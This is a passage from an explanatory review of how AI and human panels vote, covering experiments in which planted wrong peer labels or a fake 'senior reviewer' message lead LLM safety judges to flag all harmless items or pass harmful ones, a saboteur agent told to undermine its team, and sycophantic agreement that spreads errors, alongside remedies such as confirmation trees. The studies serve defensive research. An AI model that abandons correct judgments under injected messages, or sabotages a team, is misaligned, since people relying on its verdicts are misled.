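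The models judged whether items from six datasets were safe or unsafe. The items included questions to a chatbot, lines of dialogue and descriptions of everyday actions. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading six lines attributed to other reviewers, who either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. Hu and Qu had written these lines, so the models never saw one another's votes. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

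A false alarm is a harmless item that a model or panel calls unsafe. The last column shows how often the panel would have raised false alarms if the models had kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

| What the models read | Average model | Panel | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
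| Six peers give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the peers abstained, majority voting reduced false alarms. When the peers gave the wrong label, voting eliminated the few remaining correct judgments, and the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. The last column shows that the vote worked as expected. The message had already led most of the models to the wrong answer, so the result would have been the same even if their errors had been independent.

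Six equally susceptible models with a false-alarm rate of 87.5% would have flagged about 97% of harmless items. The panel did slightly worse because nearly all the resistance came from one model, which the other five could outvote. In the three datasets where Hu and Qu measured this, Qwen2.5-32B adopted an "unsafe" label only 10.5% of the time when it would otherwise have said "safe". Four other models adopted it at least 99% of the time, and OLMo-2-7B was already calling everything unsafe.

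The message also worked on easy items. Models changed their verdict on 85.7% of the harmless items they had rated 0 out of 10 for harm, compared with 65.0% of those they had rated higher. The six peers did not all have to be wrong. Qwen2.5-7B changed 6% of its correct verdicts when no peer gave the wrong label, 29% when one did and 52% when four did.

Abstaining peers also increased false alarms, although they provided no information. After being told that six reviewers had no comment, gemma-2-9B raised its average harm rating from 0.6 to 7.6 on three of the datasets. The models may have taken the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Hu and Qu therefore measured the effect of the wrong label relative to the models' answers after peers abstained, rather than their first answers.

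### When the majority did protect the panel

The same experiment includes a case where majority voting worked. When the six peers called a harmful item safe, the average model's rate of missed items rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Only Qwen2.5-7B regularly switched from "unsafe" to "safe", and the other models could outvote it.

A different message might have defeated this protection. Hu and Qu also tested a message in which a supposed senior reviewer declared harmful items safe. It changed 99.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts, 75.8% of Llama's and about a third each of gemma's and Qwen2.5-32B's, but none of Mistral's or OLMo's. Hu and Qu did not report the panel's result. If the models had changed their verdicts independently, the panel would have missed about 44% of the items that all six had judged correctly, because three "safe" votes are enough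 to prevent a flag.

Newer models are not always more resistant to wrong peer labels. Hu and Qu gave the wrong peer labels to four OpenAI models, using up to 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 78% to 95% of its correct verdicts, depending on the dataset, while the later GPT-4.1-mini abandoned only 8% to 20%. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, abandoned 12% to 58%. These small models were tested individually, so the results don't show how a panel of today's leading models would behave.

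Larger models seem to conform less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), where seven peers gave a wrong answer, models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time and those with at least 27 billion did so 7.1% of the time. If a panel's members are accurate on their own and follow wrong messages as rarely as the larger models did, a majority vote should usually correct the error.

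### Whether another voting rule helps

If a majority repeats shared mistakes, a better rule might identify the members who know the answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The models answered two-option questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question.

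The researchers compared majority voting with four other rules. Two used the models' stated confidence, one by weighting every vote and the other by taking the most confident answer. The other two used the models' predictions of how popular each answer would be. None was consistently better than majority voting, and none was better than chance at forecasting.

One of these rules chooses the answer that is more popular than the members predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes, but on average they predict that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly chooses it. This works when a minority knows the right answer and also knows that most people get it wrong. On the expert questions, the rule was wrong 80% of the time, so there was evidently no such minority among the models.

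The researchers also applied the rules to the repeated answers of each model separately. The table shows the results for 100 factual questions.

| Model | Average single answer | Majority of 25 answers | Weighted by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 73.8% |
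| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 71.2% |

Confidence weighting did better than majority voting for three models and worse for two. With only 100 questions, each voting result has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The expert questions provide even weaker evidence because there were only 35. They came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators had screened out questions that leading models could already answer, so, like Koriat's misleading questions, they are a poor guide to how often a majority is wrong in ordinary use.

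Bertalanič and Fortuna recounted the votes of teams made up of copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, using four alternatives to majority voting: weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting them by the probability the model assigned to its answer, dropping the least probable quarter of answers, and taking only the most probable answer. Accuracy differed from that of majority voting by at most about 5 percentage points, and by less than 1.3 points on average for each task.

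Weighting votes by stated confidence made almost no difference because Qwen reported at least 85 out of 100 for nearly every answer, so all votes had nearly equal weight. Qwen's ratings also had almost no correlation with the probabilities it assigned to its answers (*r* = 0.03), though this doesn't directly show how well either measure predicts accuracy.

In a newer test, reported in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (October 2026), a panel of models reported about 83% confidence on average but was right 73% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer on 73.2% of questions, compared with 73.4% for simply taking the most common answer.

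### When a model's confidence is informative

Other experiments have found useful information in models' stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. But *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports only 28% to 36% on the same measure for four families of models, which were more confident when they made things up than when they were right. Meyer and colleagues' result is based on only 17 wrong answers, and the two studies used different models and questions.

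Confidence weighting can also improve a vote. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting the answers by the model's stated confidence was more accurate than majority voting, and a confidence scale from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. A developer would therefore have to test a model's confidence on similar questions with known answers before weighting votes by it.

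A confidence measure that passes this test could still fail after a misleading message. When the false senior reviewer persuaded Qwen2.5-7B to change its verdict, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer changed by only 0.01 on average, so it was about as sure of the wrong answer as it had been of the right one. For the other three models that switched, the average change was at most 0.21. A vote weighted by these probabilities would have given the misled models nearly as much influence as before.

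### One corrupted member or a corrupted message

A panel can usually tolerate one bad member if the others answer independently. In the earlier example of nine members who are each 80% accurate, replacing one with a saboteur who always votes for the wrong answer lowers the majority's accuracy only from 98.0% to 94.4%. A misleading message that each of the nine members follows half the time lowers it to 26.7%.

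The difference is smaller when members talk before they vote, because everyone then reads the saboteur's argument. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both now outdated. The teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash landing on the moon. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team perform badly. These teams' rankings were only slightly worse than those of teams without a saboteur.

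Pappu and colleagues suggest that the models protected themselves by compromising, which diluted the saboteur's extreme ranking. The evidence is limited because they ran each condition only three times and did not test this explanation directly. Compromise is also easier with a ranking, where an item can move a few places, than with a choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

The same habit diluted good advice. When one member had the experts' ranking for the shipwreck task, and the others knew which member had it, the teams' error was still 59% larger than that member's alone. The gap grew as team size increased from two to eight. In the moon task and a third task about choosing a student president, teams did worse when members proposed compromises more often and better when they deferred to the expert.

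Teams that included newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, lost less. Pappu and colleagues report that on standard benchmarks these teams scored up to 41.1% below an ideal team that always picks a member who is right. But on four of the five benchmarks, they were within two percentage points of their best single model. On the fifth, a set of math problems, they scored 63.0%, while the best model scored 73.5%.

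### Discussion that spreads errors

A member can do more damage when there is no middle position to settle on. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took a majority vote on the models' first answers and another after the models had read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. No model was told to mislead.

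| Team | Common sense, before and after | General knowledge, before and after | School math, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6%, 74.8% | 81.4%, 82.2% | 94.0%, 94.4% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2%, 64.4% | 65.0%, 68.0% | 88.4%, 92.8% |
| Three Llama | 63.0%, 58.6% | 61.6%, 57.8% | 87.6%, 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2%, 50.2% | 51.8%, 43.6% | 82.6%, 75.8% |

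Wynn and colleagues tested ten combinations of models. Discussion lowered the accuracy of the vote for all ten on common-sense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on math. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but teams of two Llamas and one Mistral lost about seven or eight points on every task. Teams of three Llamas lost roughly half as much, so Mistral, the weakest model, seems to have misled the others. The researchers suspect that training models to please users makes them too ready to agree.

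When models give in, they tend to adopt the exact answer they were shown. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found this when several peers agreed on a wrong answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found it with a single message from another model. In 49 of the 51 cases where a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it adopted the wrong answer in the message.

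Those 51 cases involved three models but were spread over 40 questions, so on at least 29 questions the message misled only one of the three. A majority vote could have corrected these errors if the other two models were right. A corrupted message that reaches everyone is therefore most dangerous when all the members are susceptible to it, as most of Hu and Qu's models were to a false "unsafe" label.

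### Which results apply to people

The voting arithmetic is the same for people and models, but they follow wrong advice at different rates. Hu and Qu's figures imply that their models followed the wrong "unsafe" label about 71% of the time, measured against a baseline in which their peers abstained. In the human experiments described earlier, people followed wrong advice about 29% to 44% of the time. A human panel might therefore resist a message that would mislead a panel of small models, particularly on easy questions. There is also no evidence that people would call harmless items unsafe because six colleagues had abstained.

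The failures of confidence weighting may not apply to people. They arose partly because some models gave almost every answer a high rating, whereas the drone operators' ratings still contained some information after a misleading marker. Confidence weighting can also fail in the opposite way, when people who resist an AI feel less sure than those who follow it. That depends on how people weigh conflicting evidence, so experiments on models can't show how often it happens.

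Human teams may also make better use of experts. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams performed as well as their best member once they knew who that was. The researchers think one saboteur did so little harm because models compromise too readily, so their explanation may not hold for human teams.

People and models also respond differently to a dissenter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* contrasts its results with human conformity experiments, where a single ally is often enough to free someone from group pressure. Models with up to 4 billion parameters still conformed 29.2% of the time when one of the seven peers gave the right answer. The rate fell to 3.5% only when four peers did.

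## Protecting independent judgment before the vote

A voting rule can only use what members report. If nine people all adopt an AI's wrong answer, the vote is nine to zero, whether eight of them would have been right alone or none would. A rule that uses only these answers must treat the two cases alike. Stated confidence can distinguish the cases if people who doubted the AI report less confidence, and the team can then subtract the AI's evidence, as described earlier. If people have also adopted the AI's confidence, their reports no longer show which case the team is in.

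When members sometimes copy the AI, their votes lose some of the information in their own judgments. In the earlier team of nine, members are 80% accurate alone and follow an equally accurate AI half the time. A majority vote on their own judgments would be 98.0% accurate, but even the best rule based on the final votes and the AI's answer reaches only 91.1%. To recover the lost accuracy, a team has to change how it collects answers.

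### How much a person and an AI can add to each other

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate when one person and one AI together can be more accurate than either alone. In their model, both answer the same two-option question after receiving a noisy signal about it. The noise follows a bell curve with the same spread whichever answer is right, and a stronger signal produces higher confidence. The rule for combining their answers can use only those answers and their confidence ratings, and the partners can't discuss the question.

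Guo and colleagues conclude that the pair can beat its better member only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate partners who are only slightly better than chance, the threshold is roughly their accuracy, *a*. They argue that no rule of this kind can help above the threshold.

The correlation threshold doesn't hold for more accurate partners. The paper gives a threshold of 0.8 for partners who are 80% accurate, but its full formula simplifies to *a*²/(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy. That gives 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The paper also says that nearly perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, although its threshold rises with accuracy.

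The claim that no rule can help is too strong as well. Suppose the noise in the two signals has a correlation of *r* and follows a joint normal distribution, the usual way to extend such a model to two people. The best rule for equally accurate partners adds the two signals, and it is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(a)\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the partners are better than chance, this is greater than *a* for any *r* below 1. Two partners with 80% accuracy reach 88.3% if their noise is independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which takes an *r* of about 0.96, they reach only 80.2%. The benefit of combining them thus fades gradually as correlation rises, without a cutoff.

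The paper's data are consistent with this account. Guo and colleagues analyzed 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI in sorting images into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold were 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their better member. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

AI advice raises the correlation between a person's errors and the AI's. If a person working alone is as accurate as the AI and makes errors unrelated to the AI's, copying the AI's answers half the time raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5.

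### The hybrid confirmation tree

One way to avoid this is to keep the person from seeing the AI's answer. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when their vote could change the outcome.

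*Beyond AI advice* gives formulas for comparing the tree with ordinary AI advice. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

$$pa + p(1-a)p + (1-p)ap$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the second and third cases, the tiebreaker has to be right too.

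For an advised person, the formula adds the hit rate (HR) for correct advice and the false alarm rate (FAR) for incorrect advice, counting only advice that contradicts the person's own judgment. Assuming that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, their accuracy is

$$pa + p(1-a)(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-p)a\,\text{HR}$$

The table applies both formulas to a person and an AI that are each 80% accurate. It uses a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the averages from the experiments described below.

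| Person's own judgment | AI | Share of cases | Tree is right | Advised person is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong | Right | 16% | 80% | 34% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | | 100% | 89.6% | 82.2% |

The tree's whole advantage comes from cases where the first person is wrong and the AI is right. In those cases, a person who gets the AI's advice usually sticks to their mistake, while a tiebreaker with no earlier answer to defend usually avoids it. When the AI is wrong, the two methods do equally well in this example.

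The tree needs an average of 1.32 people per case here, because the first person and the AI disagree 32% of the time. A majority vote of three people would also be right 89.6% of the time by the formulas in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, but it would need an average of 2.32 people per case, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

### Ten comparisons with AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* compared the two methods on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the trees by combining the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without it.

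The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points. It needed a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The result reversed when the AI was wrong. On those cases, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. On the cases the AI got right, it was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. Since the AI was right 77% of the time on average, the gains outweighed the losses. If the gains and losses per case stayed the same, the tree would be less accurate than advised people once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

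The tree does worse than unaided people because, when the AI is wrong, it needs two people to be right instead of one. If somebody sabotaged the AI so that it was always wrong, a tree of people who are each 80% accurate would be right only 64% of the time.

The loss relative to advised people was larger than the formulas predict, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. The tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the reverse was true. The tiebreakers had seen no advice, so they can't have copied the mistake. Separate judgments remove the correlation that a cue creates, but not the correlation caused by blurry images or misleading symptoms.

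The published shares of agreement and disagreement show the same overlap between human and AI errors. They imply that unaided people erred on roughly 27% of the cases the AI got right and 43% of those it got wrong. In about a tenth of all cases, the first person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, so the case did not go to a tiebreaker.

The comparison may also understate how much AI advice misleads people. In six of the ten datasets, people had judged the same case before they saw the advice, which may have made them stick to their own view. People who see the advice and the question together might accept wrong advice more than 20% of the time.

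### Who should break the tie

Swapping the first judge and the tiebreaker doesn't change the tree's accuracy, but the tiebreaker judges fewer cases, so that role suits the person with less time. *Beyond AI advice* divided people into low, middle and high performers in five datasets where the same people had worked with and without AI. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for other high performers. With a low performer as tiebreaker, it did slightly worse than AI advice. A hospital could have junior doctors judge every case and ask senior doctors only about disagreements.

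The tree works badly if people can't do the task. In one dataset, people telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87%. People who saw the AI's prediction and its stated accuracy beat the tree by 6 points. The tree did worse in only three of the 16 conditions where the AI gave explanations or other extra information, and all three were in this dataset.

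*The hybrid confirmation tree* compared the tree with human majority votes on six datasets. Only one of these, on deepfake videos, also appears in the later paper. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than votes of 15 people. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets, so the reasons to use the tree there would be to keep a person responsible for each decision and to limit the damage if the AI fails unexpectedly.

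A team can also use the AI's settings to choose which mistakes to guard against. A clinic that would rather have false alarms than missed cancers can set the AI to call a scan malignant on weaker evidence, which sends more "benign" judgments to a second doctor. At the extreme, the AI calls every scan malignant, and two doctors must agree before the clinic clears a patient.

### Other measures and what they cost

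Teams can also protect independent judgment while still using AI advice, or keep the advice from only some members.

| Measure | What it needs | Main cost | Evidence discussed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the cue | A locked record of first answers | Time for two answers | Small group experiment |
| Show advice only on disagreement | First answers and a live comparison with the AI | Can turn right answers into wrong ones | Experiment with individuals |
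| Give members different or noisier advice | Several advisers with different errors, or added noise | Less accurate advice | Simulation and calculation |
| Leave some members unadvised | Separate displays | Those members lose the AI's help | Calculation |
| Appoint a dissenter | Discussion before the vote | Longer, less pleasant discussions | Experiment with 120 groups |
| Check agreement with the AI | An outside source of evidence | Many checks per error found | Calculation |

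### Answering before the cue appears

Asking people to answer first doesn't guarantee that they will use advice better. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), some participants saw an algorithm's prediction with each offender's profile, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. The study found no sign that seeing the algorithm's prediction first anchored people's answers to it.

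*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) varied when small teams of students saw an AI's advice. Each student answered 19 logic puzzles alone. Some teams then discussed each puzzle and chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion first. The AI was right on the first nine puzzles and on 13 of the 19 overall.

Teams that discussed the puzzles before seeing the AI's suggestions copied fewer of its errors but rejected more of its good advice. Their final accuracy was 75%, compared with 79% for teams that saw the AI's suggestions first. The difference is less than one puzzle per team, and there were only six or seven teams (the paper's figures are inconsistent). The teams that discussed first also started with weaker individual answers and had one minute to consider the AI's suggestion, while the others had two. The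 experiment is too small to show which order is better.

Even if answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't change people's final answers, a team that records first answers can vote on those and add the AI as a separate voter, while everyone still gets its advice.

### Advice only on disagreement

Another option is to show people the AI's answer only when it differs from theirs. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Each participant judged 40 pairs without advice and 40 with the AI's answer on screen from the start. For another 40, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their own.

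People were about equally accurate whether they saw the AI's answer from the start or only when they disagreed with it, and more accurate than without any advice. Those who saw it only when they disagreed were right on 93.2% of pairs, slightly more than the AI alone. But they did significantly worse than those who saw it from the start on pairs the AI got wrong. The published breakdown implies that they were right on about 62% of those pairs, compared with 72%.

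Kokje and colleagues attribute this to people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, which happened on 25.6% of the AI's errors. These people saw no advice, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. But advice repeating their wrong answer would hardly have corrected them. On a two-option question, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is right, so showing advice only on disagreement meant that the wrong advice reached only people who had answered correctly. About 16% of them switched to the wrong answer. Each condition included only three AI errors per person, so the comparison with the other kind of advice is uncertain.

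The experiment did not involve teams, but its figures show why a team might vote on first answers. The majority-vote rows below are for nine people with these accuracy rates, assuming they err independently on each kind of pair.

| | First answers | Answers after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, AI wrong | 74% | 62% |
| Individual, all pairs | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| Majority of nine, AI wrong | 95% | 78% |
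| Majority of nine, all pairs | 99.5% | 98.4% |

Advice made individuals more accurate but would make their majority vote less accurate. Many people probably misjudged some of the same pairs of faces, so real majorities would do worse than the figures in both columns.

The experiment also offers some hope for confidence weighting, because people who rejected wrong advice were more confident in their final answer than people who gave in to it. But participants who shared the AI's mistake from the start never rated their confidence, so the results don't show whether a weighted vote would have corrected the AI's errors.

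In another of the experiments, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer, and they did so on 26.5% of pairs. They followed the advice more readily after asking for it, but their overall accuracy was about the same as when it appeared automatically.

### Different or noisier advice

If every member had a different AI adviser and the advisers erred independently, copying their advice would not make members' errors correlated. In the team of nine, members would still be 80% accurate after following their advisers half the time, but their majority would be right 98.0% of the time instead of 85.3%. Real AI models often make the same mistakes, so using separate models would achieve only part of this gain.

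*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes giving a person a second adviser as a common remedy when people rely too heavily on one human adviser. This might also help with AI, since people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment kept far more of their correct answers when one of three AI advisers dissented.

Random noise can also weaken a biased adviser's influence. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) simulates officials who decide whether to detain people. An official starts with a belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that a person is guilty. Biased advice changes this belief to *z*^β, and the official detains the person if the result is at least 0.5.

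When officials' starting beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.5, biased advice raises the share of people detained from 50% to 75%. Adding uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to the advice lowers the share to 66.7%, because the noise makes the officials' decisions depend less on the bias. The officials were simulated, and they judged different people separately instead of voting on one case.

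A similar calculation for a nine-member voting team shows the drawbacks of adding noise. Suppose software reversed one in five of the AI's cues, separately for each member. The majority's accuracy would rise from 85.3% to 88.4%, but each member's would fall from 80% to 74%. The organization would also be deliberately giving its own staff false information. Showing them no cue would be more honest, and in this example it would raise the majority's accuracy to 98.0%.

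### Leaving some members unadvised

A team can also hide the cue from some of its members. If a share *u* of a large team sees no cue, the average follow rate falls from *f* to *f*(1 − *u*). The majority can then outvote a misleading cue if

$$f(1-u)<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

If members are 80% accurate alone and follow the AI half the time, this means leaving more than a quarter of the team without the AI's advice. The table applies the same assumptions to a team of nine with an AI that is 80% accurate.

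| Unadvised members | Majority right, AI wrong | Majority right, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 91.5% |
| 6 | 87.8% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 98.0% |

These are calculations from the copying model, not experimental results. In them, leaving members unadvised lowers the team's accuracy only slightly, because nine people with 80% accuracy hardly need the AI. Hiding a good AI from people who are barely better than chance, like the readers of hotel reviews, would lower accuracy much more.

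Members who have not seen the AI's advice can also help the team detect an error. If most of them choose a different answer while most advised members accept the AI's answer, the team has reason to suspect that the advice is misleading. To make this comparison, the team has to record who saw the advice and keep the two groups from talking before they vote.

### Appointed dissenters

Teams that discuss a question can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view whatever they believe. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that this dissent isn't authentic and that the role can make the person less accepted in the group. A language model in the role would avoid the second problem because it has no social standing to lose.

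Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 120 groups of two or three people. They built on an earlier experiment, *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), in which groups followed wrong AI advice more than individuals did.

Each group predicted whether eight defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and then voted by majority. The researchers had removed Black defendants with relatively few earlier offenses from the AI's training data. In the experiment's pool of cases, the AI was right about 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

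GPT-3.5-turbo, a now-outdated language model, played the devil's advocate in four of the five conditions, arguing against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. In some groups it only raised three points at the start, and in others it replied throughout the discussion.

Only the advocate that argued against the AI throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate (*p* = 0.047). The researchers compared four advocates on three outcomes, so one result out of 12 this close to the usual limit of 0.05 could easily be chance. No advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The improvement in accuracy was also mainly for defendants like those in the AI's training data, not for those it judged least accurately.

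Groups with this advocate talked longer, and their members rated their own performance lowest, although their decisions were the most accurate. Some participants got tired of an advocate that repeated itself and agreed to ignore it.

An advocate that always opposes the AI does not show when the AI is wrong. It helps only if people can judge its arguments, as the human judges in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues could. Otherwise it may only make them trust the AI less, even when the AI is right. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found this pattern among individuals, who accepted less of the wrong advice from an AI acting as devil's advocate but also less of its correct advice.

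### Checking cases where everyone agrees

The confirmation tree sends disagreements to another person, but the AI errors that mislead the most members produce agreement. A team could therefore treat agreement with the AI as a reason to send some cases to an outside checker. The number of errors this would find depends on how often members copy the AI. The table shows the team of nine with a follow rate of 0.5.

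| Members who agree with the AI | Share of questions | Chance that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31.2% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 32.2% | 3.8% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| 5 or 6 | 14.2% | 70.7% |

Checking unanimous answers would find about one error per 155 checks. Checking narrow majorities that side with the AI would be much more useful, because they make up only 14.2% of questions but account for about two thirds of the team's mistakes. If an unadvised person who is 80% accurate decided those cases, team accuracy would rise from 85.3% to 92.5%.

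When members copy the AI heavily, checking narrow majorities misses most of its errors. If members follow the AI 90% of the time, they unanimously agree with it on 76% of questions, and about one in eight of those answers is wrong. Narrow majorities are rare because too few members disagree with the AI. A team that doesn't know how often its members follow the AI can start by checking a random sample of unanimous answers. In the face-matching experiment, where people gave their first answers without advice, they and the AI agreed on about 85% of pairs and were both wrong on about one in 44 of those.

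These calculations assume that the checker finds the case no harder than any other. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers were right less than half the time when they had to overrule a wrong AI. Another person looking at the same image may repeat the mistake even without having seen the cue, so a biopsy or a picture from a second camera would be a better check.
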